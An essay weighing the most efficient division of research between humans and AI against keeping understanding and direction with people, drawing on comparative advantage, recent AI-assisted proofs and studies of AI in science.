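# Why the most efficient division of research between humans and AI may not be the one to choose

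## What an efficient division of research is

Research involves picking a question, thinking of a way to answer it, running the experiment or writing the proof, and checking whether the result holds up. Laboratories, universities and funders have always had to decide who does each part. Until recently they could choose only among people, who used instruments and ordinary software. AI systems can now do many of these parts too, some of them faster and better than the people who used to do them. So researchers have to think about delegation, which means letting an AI system carry out a research task or make a research decision that a person would otherwise handle.

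The efficient allocation is the assignment of research tasks to humans and AI that yields the most output, on a stated measure, from the time and money available. One way to decide how much research to delegate to AI is to find this allocation and adopt it. The desirable allocation is the assignment people have most reason to choose once they have considered everything they value, including how people do the work and who decides. The two may be the same, but they are defined differently, so someone who has found the efficient allocation still has to argue that it is also the desirable one.

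### Optimal for what?

An option is optimal only for a particular objective and set of limits. An engineer who asks a computer for the best design has to supply an objective function, which is a formula for the quantity to maximize, and a list of limits, such as a budget or a deadline. If either changes, a different design may be best.

This happens even between goals that sound nearly identical. Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, studied programs that do research in a loop: a language model proposes a solution, a test scores it, and the model tries again. One can judge such a program by its best score when the budget runs out, or by its best score so far, averaged over all trials. The average rewards programs that get good results early. Suppose two systems have 500 trials each. System A scores 0 for the first 100 trials, then finds a solution that scores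 0.6 and never improves on it. System B's best score is 0.2 for the first 400 trials and 0.8 for the last 100. B ends with the better result, but A has the better average, 0.48 against 0.32.

Yang and Cao found this kind of split when they ran four search methods on twelve programming tasks, with the same language model proposing the solutions each time. No method was the most efficient on every task. Beam search, which keeps a pool of promising candidates and extends them, often made the fastest early progress. Tree search and evolutionary search often caught up or overtook it later. A laboratory that can run 50 trials may therefore need a different method from one that can run 500, even though both want the best program.

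### What AI already does in research

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. He found it working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of them had compiled it, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Mathematicians now knew that the hypothesis was true but did not yet understand why, and the maintainers looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas in the proof.

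Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, complained that many people had read this as a case of AI working alone, and pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work over a period of months. That seems right about this proof, but not about everything AI does in mathematics. In August a small team at Anthropic had Claude formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting the known proof so that Lean can check it. A group of Claude agents worked largely on their own for eleven days. The humans sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Formalizing a known proof is a different job from finding a new one, but it used to take expert mathematicians years.

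After OpenAI's models solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), he no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

AI companies also use AI on their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to track how much of this work AI does. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI system does most of the task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. According to IT之家's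 *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation. The 26% is best read as a rough figure in a steep upward trend, because a company's AI model grading its own contribution is not ideal evidence.

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the outside evaluation group METR looked at Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and concluded that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic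 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the basis for these conclusions.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credits AI with some of the laboratory's progress. In an interview published on November 29, 2026, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help scientists design and debug their successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But Owen, writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concluded from early evidence that it cannot yet do so.

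So people and AI can both do a good deal of research, and people are still contributing. Who should do what?

### A worked example

In an invented case, a finding needs one idea and one check. In an hour, an AI system can produce 20 ideas or carry out 4 checks, while a person can produce 1 idea or carry out 2 checks. There are 100 AI hours and 100 human hours available, and the goal is to produce as many findings as possible.

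People should still do research even though the AI system is better at both jobs, because its hours are limited. Working alone for 100 hours, it would spend about 17 on ideas and 83 on checks, and produce 333 findings. Anything useful that people do in their own 100 hours adds to that total.

What they should do depends on opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by using time or money one way instead of the best other way. In an hour, the AI system can do 4 checks or produce 20 ideas, so it gives up 5 ideas for each check. A person gives up half an idea for each check, a tenth as much, even though people check at half the speed. Economists call this a comparative advantage, which means giving up less other work to do a task than someone else would, even if that other is better at everything. The AI system has the comparative advantage in ideas, since it gives up a fifth of a check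 for each idea, while a person gives up two checks.

The efficient allocation therefore puts every person on checks. They carry out 200. The AI system spends 25 hours producing 500 ideas and its other 75 hours on the remaining 300 checks, which makes 500 findings. If people insist on having some of the ideas themselves, the total falls:

| Human hours on ideas | Human hours on checks | AI hours on ideas | AI hours on checks | Findings |
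|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 500 |
| 50 | 50 | 18.75 | 81.25 | 425 |
| 100 | 0 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 350 |

In every row, the AI system splits its time so that there are equal numbers of ideas and checks, because an unchecked idea is worth nothing here.

Each human hour moved from checks to ideas reduces the number of findings by one and a half. In that hour, the person adds one idea but does two fewer checks. The AI system can make up the two checks in half an hour, but it would otherwise have produced ten ideas in that time, so the net loss is nine ideas. A finding takes the AI system as long as six ideas (one for the idea, five for the check), so losing nine ideas is equivalent to losing one and a half findings.

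People add 167 findings to what the AI system would have produced alone if they spend all their time on checks, and 17 if they spend it all on ideas.

David Ricardo formalized the principle in 1817 to explain trade, and a 2026 essay on the economics website Econlib explains it with a master weaver and an apprentice. The master winds yarn faster than the apprentice, but every hour the master spends winding is an hour away from the loom, so the apprentice winds bobbins all day. The essay then applies this to AI, where the scarce resource is time for people and computing power for AI systems. As long as computing power is scarce, it will be wasteful to use it on some tasks. The theory shows that both sides can gain from specializing but, as the essay acknowledges, not how they will share the gains. It also leaves out whether people enjoy the work they specialize in. In the research example,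 people spend their working lives checking a machine's ideas, which they may or may not enjoy.

An efficient division does not always give the ideas to AI. Suppose that the AI system in the example improves from 4 checks an hour to 60. In the time it takes to do one check, it could now produce only a third of an idea, while a person could produce half an idea. The comparative advantage in checking therefore passes to the AI, and the efficient allocation puts every person on ideas, which yields 1,575 findings, against 1,550 if they all check. Something like this could happen in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can easily check a formal proof. Yang and Cao expect the opposite in most sciences, with language models making proposals abundant and checking them, in a wet laboratory or a clinical trial for example, becoming the scarce step. Either way, whether people get the interesting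 part of the work depends on these ratios and can change when they do.

The example also crudely assumes that all ideas are equally good and that people who never come up with ideas stay just as good at checking them.

### Software that allocates research effort

Computers already solve allocation problems of this kind. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides, during a research project, where to direct effort next. It divides effort among the research directions of AI agents, with no human workers, but it has the same ingredients as the example above: a goal, a budget, and several competing uses for the budget.

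PrimeScientist has two AI agents. The first writes research plans and revises them based on results. The second carries out a plan by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results. The software keeps all the plans in a branching tree so that it can return to directions it has set aside. At each step it picks a plan from the tree. If the plan hasn't been run, the second agent runs it. If the plan already has a result, the first agent proposes up to three variations.

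The software chooses among the tested branches at random, weighting each by its average score raised to a power. The power is 1 divided by the fraction of the budget left, up to a maximum of 10. Suppose two branches have average scores of 0.8 and 0.4. With the whole budget left, the power is 1 and the software is twice as likely to choose the better branch. With half the budget left, the power is 2 and the odds are four to one. With a tenth left, the power is 10 and the odds are more than a thousand to one. The system therefore explores while there is still time to use what it learns, and later concentrates on the branches that have scored well.

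Its objective is the best score among all the attempts in a run, averaged over the runs that a selection policy might produce. In the main experiments, its budget is 1.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) per task, which covers both planning and carrying out the plans. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the budget excludes elapsed time and the hours of computer processing that the experiments use. The objective also has no term for whether anyone can explain the winning result, or for who chose the task. These omissions are no fault in an engineering paper, but a manager who adopted its objective for a whole institute would adopt them too.

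Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, a simpler loop in which one agent edits a program, runs it, and keeps or discards the change. They used twelve tasks in which a system tries to rediscover known findings about AI, scored from 0 to 1 for agreement with those findings. PrimeScientist averaged 0.7738 in 13.33 attempts per task, and AutoResearch averaged 0.7018 in 27.0. However, each system had only one search per task, and a single task accounts for much of the difference in scores. Without that task, the averages are 0.7533 and 0.7266.

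A more careful test used a smaller model and ran three searches per system on each of six software-optimization tasks. The scores were nearly the same, 0.4363 for PrimeScientist and 0.4359 for AutoResearch, but PrimeScientist made 21.6 attempts on average and AutoResearch made 28.4. PrimeScientist therefore seems to need fewer attempts, though it may not produce better results.

Whether fewer attempts make a system more efficient again depends on what one counts. Both systems had the same token limit, but PrimeScientist uses some of its tokens to plan what to try, and a round of planning can use about as many tokens as a whole attempt. The six-task comparison is a tie for a laboratory that pays only for tokens, but PrimeScientist is clearly better if every attempt ties up expensive equipment.

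### The argument against simply adopting the efficient allocation

The argument has four steps, and each of them could be wrong.

1. *An allocation is efficient only relative to a goal and a set of limits.* This is close to being true by definition. What would make it idle is a single division of labour that came out best on every goal anyone cares about. If putting people on checks produced the most findings, and also left them understanding the most and most in control of what they study, there would be nothing to argue about. So a critic can attack this step by showing that the goals never pull apart in practice.

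2. *Research serves goals besides output.* People may want understanding, which means being able to explain, question and extend a result, as opposed to knowing that it is correct. They may want individual autonomy, a researcher's freedom to choose their own questions and methods. A society may want to decide together what to study and what to do with the results. Philosophers and scientists disagree about which of these belong among the aims of science, but the step needs only one of them. To test it, hold output fixed. Imagine two institutes that produce the same 500 findings, and suppose that at one of them the staff chose the questions and understand the answers. If nobody has a reason to prefer that institute, except that they expect more findings from it later, then the other goals are only means to output and this step is false.

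3. *Some of these goals need humans to do or direct the work.* Here the critic has more room. Perhaps an AI tutor could give people as good a grasp of a proof as they would have got by working on it. Perhaps a public vote on research priorities every few years would give a society all the control it wants. In that case people could adopt the efficient allocation, add the tutor and the vote, and lose nothing. Some goals do look immune to this treatment, since a person who wants to work something out for themselves can't have an AI system do it for them. But even then the critic can say that a hobby would do, and that professional research doesn't have to provide it.

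4. *So the division that yields the most output can be worse than one that yields less.* The word "can" matters, because the first three steps show only that there may be something to set against lost output. They don't show that it weighs more. In the worked example, people who spend half their time on ideas give up 75 findings out of 500. If the findings are treatments for a fatal disease, that is very hard to defend. If they are theorems that nobody is waiting for, it is much easier. To refute this step a critic would have to show that the lost findings matter more even in the easy cases, or that people could use the extra output to buy back whatever they had lost. It isn't enough to reply that one should put the other goals into the objective function and maximize that. The new optimum might well be the row with 425 findings, and then the critic has agreed that the row with 500 was the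 worse choice.

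## The case for giving each task to whoever does it best

People can favor the most efficient division of research on the grounds that research is for those who use its results, and that researchers shouldn't slow it down because they enjoy the work or want to stay in charge of it. They can hold this view and still value things other than output.

### The competence rule

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) argues that tasks should go to humans, AI systems or mixed teams according to demonstrated competence, the information each has, risk and accountability, and not according to "assumptions about what either kind of agent ought to do". King has been giving scientific work to machines for more than twenty years, and helped build Adam, a robot that chose and ran its own experiments on yeast genes.

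The rule doesn't favour AI as such. King thinks people are still better at choosing important questions and at improvising when an experiment goes wrong, so for now they should keep those jobs. But he expects the division to shift, as it did in chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a person and a program play as a team, with the person supplying strategic judgement and the program calculating. Human input that helps a weak program can be useless or even harmful to a strong one, and King expects the same to happen in science.

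A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments. On average, a person working with an AI system did better than a person alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI system was better than the person, adding the person often made the result worse. Losses were especially common when the task was to make a decision.

Suppose an AI system makes the right call on 90 out of 100 drug candidates, and a scientist overrules 20 of its 100 calls. If the scientist corrects 5 of the AI's 10 mistakes but also reverses 15 of its correct calls, together they get only 80 right.

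Under this rule, people can still have work once AI is better at everything, because "whoever does it best" has to mean whoever has the comparative advantage, as in the worked example above. The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found arose when a person and an AI system shared a task. A laboratory can avoid them by giving people tasks of their own, so an efficient laboratory might employ many people and let very few of them overrule the AI.

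King would keep human control where mistakes are dangerous. A laboratory scientist, for example, might let AI pick the routine experiments but insist on approving any that are hazardous or irreversible. He also wants AI systems to teach people what they discover, and would judge the teaching by whether people can then solve problems they couldn't solve before. He therefore shares his critics' concern for understanding, but they disagree about tasks that AI does better, at no extra risk, and that people would still like to keep. Under the competence rule, that wish doesn't count. A critic can answer that people may have reasons to do a task themselves that don't depend on who does it best.

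Scientists already seem to follow something like this rule. Economists analysed 207,000 research sessions for Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) and, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), had a language model rate how well AI could do each research task. Scientists used Claude for the top-rated fifth of tasks two to four times as much as the time those tasks take would suggest. They hardly used it for the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work. But they also made little use of it for generating ideas, which they had ranked among their most important tasks. They may find AI worse at this or want to have the ideas themselves, and usage figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

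### A test of competence: building theories

Giving each task to whoever does it best requires measuring competence, which is hard for work as open-ended as coming up with a theory. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in 13 senior researchers, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models.

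The subject was academic writing about inequality. Li and colleagues had a large set of papers and knew certain features of each, such as the estimated share of women among its authors and whether it appeared in a social science journal. Participants predicted which features, and which pairs of features, would best indicate that a paper discussed racial inequality or gender inequality, and in which direction. They also wrote a theory to explain their predictions. Then they saw the real patterns that a machine-learning analysis had found in the data, and could revise their theories.

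A perfect prediction scored 1, a random one about 0 and an exactly opposite one −1. Li and colleagues scored each participant individually, then pooled the predictions of all the people and of all the AI systems:

| What participants predicted | Average person | Average AI system | People pooled | AI systems pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
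| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

Individual AI systems predicted clearly better than individual people for pairs of features on race and slightly better for single features on gender. The other two individual comparisons were ties. Pooling predictions helped people more, because theirs differed more and their errors partly cancelled out. The pooled human prediction was significantly better than the pooled AI prediction for single features on race, but no other pooled difference was statistically significant. The human advantage on single features held even when Li and colleagues compared groups of equal size.

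So the winner can depend on whether one is choosing a single theorist or a group. Time matters too. The people spent 2.69 hours each on average, so a group of 25 would spend about 67 hours. Someone who cares only about efficiency would want to know what else those researchers could have done with that time.

How competence is measured also matters. Two senior academics rated a sample of the theories without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them, and strongly preferred the AI theories, which were longer and had more causal paths. But more complicated theories didn't predict the data any better, so a laboratory that assigned theory building based on expert ratings would partly be rewarding complexity.

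*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), an essay mostly about the dangers of AI-driven science, lists freedom from confirmation bias among the advantages of AI. Li and colleagues' results support this only in part. After seeing the real patterns, the AI systems changed their theories 42% more than people did. However, people made bigger changes when their predictions had been further off, and the AI systems showed no such tendency. Making bigger changes isn't much of an advantage if they have little to do with how wrong the predictions were.

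The main caveat is that some participants may not have tried very hard, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend that future studies reward accuracy. They excluded two people who clicked through the survey in under 20 minutes, but the median time was only 2.15 hours, which is very little for two subjects' worth of theories. With a month, people might have done much better, though an efficiency comparison would have to count the extra time. Li and colleagues also describe the project as a single case study whose rigid format may have suited language models.

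### The moral argument

The moral argument for the competence rule is that lives sometimes depend on how fast research goes. Medical research exists to help patients. If AI could find a treatment sooner, reserving the work for people would mean that some patients die waiting. Researchers may get satisfaction from solving the problem themselves, but they could find it elsewhere, and the patients have no alternative. Few people would accept a surgeon choosing a slower, riskier operation because it was more interesting to perform.

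Heidari and Mohseni (2026) give one of the clearest statements of this argument in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, as an objection to their own view. The objection is that if people keep the research for themselves when AI could have found a cure years earlier, patients die as a result. In their version, the objector can accept that understanding is a good reason for individuals to do science but deny that it justifies funders paying for slower science. This is a strong point because most researchers spend other people's money.

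King nearly makes the argument himself. He names antimicrobial resistance, cancer and future pandemics among the problems that science has to solve, and calls AI the only feasible way to make science productive enough to do so.

The heads of AI companies have made the most dramatic predictions about how much AI could speed up research. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, and thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that designing a drug might take months or weeks instead of years. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) quote both men in *AI in Science* and think it reasonable to discount their predictions, because the two may be too optimistic and because optimism helps them raise money.

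Amodei was forecasting a tenfold speed-up once powerful AI exists, so it is too early to call him wrong, but medicine hasn't sped up like that yet. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reported in September 2026 that drug discovery and experimental biology had seen nothing like the acceleration in mathematics. A lack of scientific ability in AI isn't always the reason. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude can design protein binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, at least as well as leading human experts. It adds that much of the work of speeding up drug development has more to do with policy and operations than with scientific capability.

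### How much time would delegation save?

Suppose that a new drug takes 12 years, of which 3.6 go on discovering a promising compound and the other 8.4 on trials, approval and manufacturing. If AI speeds up discovery and nothing else, the savings look like this:

| Speed of discovery | Discovery (years) | Total (years) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 3.6 | 12 | 0% |
| Twice as fast | 1.8 | 10.2 | 15% |
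| Ten times as fast | 0.36 | 8.76 | 27% |
| Instant | 0 | 8.4 | 30% |

Even instant discovery would save only 30% of the time, making the whole process about 1.4 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to shorten the trials, approval and manufacturing as well. Agrawal and colleagues describe a similar calculation for the whole economy by the economist Chad Jones. Cognitive work accounts for roughly a third of economic output, and he calculates that even infinite automation of it would raise output by only 50%, because everything else would still limit production.

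Still, 30% of 12 years is a long time to a patient. If the disease kills 10,000 people a year and the drug would save half of them, having it 3.6 years sooner saves 18,000 lives. But not all of those lives depend on whether people keep part of the work. Suppose that discovery would take one year if people chose the approach and AI did most of the rest. Keeping people involved would then delay the drug by one year, and 5,000 more patients would die. That is far fewer than 18,000, but still a great many deaths to accept for the sake of researchers' job satisfaction.

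AI could also raise the share of compounds that work, which the table leaves out. Suppose one in ten compounds that enter trials works, and AI could find compounds of which one in five work. The same trials would then produce twice as many drugs, even if each drug still took 8.4 years to get through them. Success rates multiply rather than adding up as durations do. Agrawal and colleagues model the productivity of science as the product of four terms, for generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. A defender of the efficiency view should therefore care more about whether AI finds better compounds than about whether it finds them sooner.

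Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection.

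Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking is left with a little over five. These are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users.

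The backlogs weaken the argument from delay. If hospitals can run 20 trials a year and 60 compounds are already waiting, discovering the next compound a year sooner doesn't increase the number of drugs tested. It helps only if the new compound is good enough to be tested ahead of those already waiting. Under those conditions, letting people do more of the discovery would do patients little harm, and the efficient use of a spare researcher or dollar would be to speed up the trials.

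Fields with less physical work have more to gain. According to PyTorchKR, Anthropic's economists modelled output in statistics and computer science and found it would roughly double with AI's current abilities, and rise by up to 15 or 16 times if AI did every step that isn't physical. They present these as scenarios, not forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the same research, adds that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

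Most scientists who use AI expect it to speed up their fields. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, and 98% of survey respondents expected faster discovery. That is unsurprising from people who had signed up to use it. Liao and colleagues also warn that speeding up only some tasks may do little for science overall.

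### The reply that treatments can come before explanations

Heidari and Mohseni accept, for the sake of argument, that AI is more accurate and efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They still think that science should remain human-led. Their main reply to the objection that this would lead to more deaths is that patients needn't wait for an explanation. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still use lithium that way. If AI finds a treatment and clinical trials show that it works, doctors can use it while researchers try to explain it. The treatment would be labelled in the scientific record as verified but not yet understood.

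This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that valuing understanding means withholding medicines. It is a less complete reply to concerns about discovery, because doctors could use anaesthesia only after somebody had found it. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI propose candidate treatments, which removes much of the delay, but their two-part test for delegation still reserves some of the work for people, which may take time. They would also allow exceptions in emergencies.

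They add that when nobody understands something, people are less able to anticipate or correct the consequences of using it. That is a reason to find out how a drug works if millions of people will take it for decades, but a much weaker reason for a dying patient to wait. They also argue that humanity's survival could ultimately depend on people being able to rebuild or replace the systems they rely on. This may be true, but it is a reason to keep enough experts across science as a whole, and has little bearing on whether people should do the research on any particular cancer drug.

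Heidari and Mohseni concede that these replies don't remove the drawback altogether. Money and time spent on understanding a treatment that already works could have gone toward finding a new one. In the worked example from the previous section, moving 20 of the 100 human hours from checking to explaining would reduce findings from 500 to about 467. Some of that loss might be recovered later, if an explanation leads to a better drug or reveals a danger early. Heidari and Mohseni don't rely on this, though. They think understanding and self-determination are worth the loss.

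### Where the efficiency view is strongest

The efficiency view is most convincing when people urgently need a result, a reliable test can show whether it works, they can use it safely before anyone can explain it, and the delegated step is the bottleneck. Screening thousands of compounds against a drug-resistant infection could meet these conditions. It would be hard to justify having people do the screening more slowly so they could enjoy it or learn from it.

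The view is weaker when research aims to explain something. King himself warns against judging science by throughput, because one deep explanation may contribute more than hundreds of narrow optimisations. Counting findings can therefore mismeasure even the output of such research.

At present, the fields where delegating to AI saves the most time are often not the ones where delay causes the most deaths. AI has sped up mathematics enormously, but patients' lives rarely depend on a new theorem. Many patients are waiting for drugs, which require slow physical experiments and trials. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that the physical experiments people can automate are still mostly in chemistry, and that work involving animals is much harder to automate. As automation spreads to more of these experiments, keeping people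 in the parts of medical research that AI does better will lead to more deaths than it does now.

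## The case for keeping understanding and direction with humans

If AI became better than people at every part of science, the competence rule would leave people only the work that AI systems didn't have time to do. Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher of science at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that people should lead research even then. Their argument doesn't rely on the flaws of current AI systems, so better models wouldn't undermine it. It also doesn't depend on whether AI will pursue the goals people want.

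### An oracle that never explains

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly. People could ask it for a vaccine against a new virus or a proof of an old conjecture, and get one. The oracle never explains why an answer is correct, and people may be unable to work that out themselves. Heidari and Mohseni think people should use the answers anyway. But somebody would still have to decide what to ask and what the answers mean for human life. Nobody could explain why the vaccine worked, and nobody could continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

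Yehuda Rav described a similar oracle for mathematics in 1999. As Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) recount in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, he thought it would doom the subject, because mathematicians invent most of their methods and concepts while looking for proofs. A defender of efficiency can reply that people who want the methods only to solve problems can do without them, since the oracle solves the problems. Rav's worry is justified only if people also want the methods and concepts for their own sake.

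The oracle's silence matters a lot, because if it explained its answers to anyone who asked, people could understand them without doing the research. They would still have to choose the questions, and they might need practice to be able to carry on alone, as someone who has only read about surgery can't operate. So the oracle is a better argument for human understanding than for human researchers. Whether the first requires the second depends on how people acquire and keep skills.

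### The aim of science and its three grounds

Heidari and Mohseni hold that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding of the world", in the service of human ends. They distinguish understanding from knowledge, which a person can get by being told. For them, understanding means being able to explain a claim, along with its methods and limits; to challenge it and, if necessary, reject it; and to continue the work without depending on a particular AI system. AI can often help with explanations, so they worry more about the other two abilities.

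"Collective" means that no single person has to understand everything, as long as people together do. "Durable" means that each generation passes on the ability to understand, and doesn't merely store the results.

Philosophers disagree about whether science progresses by accumulating knowledge, as Alexander Bird holds, or by increasing understanding, as Finnur Dellsén does. On Bird's view, an archive of correct findings that nobody can explain is progress. Heidari and Mohseni side with Dellsén and call such an archive potential progress. But their main argument depends only on the claim that understanding is one of the aims of science and that other aims can't replace it.

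They give three grounds for the aim:

- *Intrinsic:* understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake, over and above the knowledge that comes with it.
- *Instrumental:* people who understand something can anticipate, diagnose and correct failures, including failures of AI. An AI system that has been accurate so far may not be accurate in a new field, and may not pursue people's ends. A check on this can't rest wholly on the system itself.
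- *Collective self-determination:* a society governs itself only if people can decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest or correct what they don't understand.

The instrumental argument, that human understanding helps catch errors, should appeal to the most people, since even someone who cares only about output wants errors caught. But people can often check an answer without understanding it. A clinical trial can show that a drug works, and the proof checker Lean can show that a proof is valid, both independently of the AI system that came up with the drug or the proof. Understanding matters most for safety where no such test exists, for example when a side effect would take thirty years to appear.

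The intrinsic reason for keeping understanding and direction with humans doesn't depend on AI going wrong, but it is hard to weigh against the lives that can be lost when research is slower. As for self-determination, most citizens don't understand vaccines or particle physics now, but they still have some say over science budgets. They seem to need access to people who do understand and whom they can question.

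In *Automating the Practice of Science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) suggest that human understanding may be worth more than better predictions in basic science, whereas the case for automation is stronger in applied science and engineering. King, who defends the competence rule, is a co-author, so the two camps disagree less than their slogans imply.

### A test for delegation

Heidari and Mohseni turn the aim into a two-part test, and a task must pass both parts before researchers delegate it to AI. The first part, understanding, requires that the scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so. The second, direction, requires that accountable humans still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. Public institutions and affected communities should have authority over the goals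 and uses of research, and researchers over hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

Heidari and Mohseni would let AI propose research questions, which it can do faster than a committee. But they require a named researcher to answer for each question the team pursues, endorse it for reasons the researcher can state, and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. They would require this even if the AI knew people's values perfectly. They don't require the researcher to have thought of the question, because nobody could tell whether a person had really chosen one that an AI had ranked first.

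This makes the rule easy to enforce but also easy to satisfy. A researcher could accept the AI's top suggestion fifty times in a row, give a sensible reason each time, and still comply with the rule. If she never rejects a suggestion, it is hard to say that she is directing the research, even if she has the formal authority to do so.

Heidari and Mohseni allow the most delegation in checking proofs. If mathematicians wrote a proof and understand it, they can leave AI to translate it into Lean and check it, because checking adds little to what they understand. If an AI system wrote the proof, the same check shows only that the theorem is true. Whether to delegate therefore depends on who understands the work rather than on the kind of task or tool. In either case, people have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant, because Lean only checks that the proof establishes that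 statement. In the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, that statement was the one line of Lean that humans wrote.

*Interpreting a result.* Suppose a trial finds that a drug cuts the yearly death rate from 10% to 8% but leaves one patient in ten permanently tired. Someone must judge whether the drug caused the fall or the trial was flawed, and whether two fewer deaths a year per hundred patients are worth the tiredness. Heidari and Mohseni want people to make the final judgement on both questions. If AI settles the first, the research community has to take its answer on trust, and the answer to the second depends on what people value.

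They also advise researchers to form their own interpretation before looking at the AI's. Seeing the AI's first tends to anchor people and lets them skip the work that would have led them to understand the result. This is only advice, since no one can check which interpretation came first. Colleagues can still use a talk or a reply to reviewers to check whether the researchers can defend their conclusion without AI.

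The test permits more delegation than the phrase "human-led research" suggests. Even the efficient allocation in the worked example, where AI generates all the ideas and people check them, could pass if people chose the questions and understood each idea well enough to judge it. It would fail if people merely ran a prescribed procedure on ideas nobody could explain, or if, after some years, nobody could come up with an idea without the AI system.

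The understanding part of the test is hard to apply to a whole community. Suppose 200 laboratories can carry out a technique without AI. Any one of them can delegate it to AI and truthfully point out that 199 others still have the skill. If they all reason this way, the skill disappears, although no single decision failed the test. Heidari and Mohseni's main safeguard is training in which new researchers would do the skill-building parts of each job without AI until they were competent.

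The test also has an exception for emergencies with exceptional stakes. People could suspend the requirement that humans understand the research to get a faster result, but they would have to decide this democratically and disclose it, and researchers would later have to give priority to understanding the result. The requirement that humans direct the research would still apply.

### Verified and understood findings

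Heidari and Mohseni call a finding verified if someone has checked it by methods the community accepts, such as replication or a formal proof. They call a verified finding understood if the community's members can also explain, defend and contest it. Mathematicians have argued over this difference for about fifty years because of the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in which a computer checked more cases than any person could survey. People disagreed about whether this was a proof or merely showed that the theorem was true.

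In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston attributed the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof", and thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He compared it to people new to computers printing out the first 10,000 prime numbers, then finding they didn't want the list. In his view, mathematicians produce ways for people to understand mathematics, and theorems are a means to that. For example, someone who knows the definition of a derivative can still learn something by thinking of it as the slope of a curve, then as a speed, then as the best straight-line approximation.

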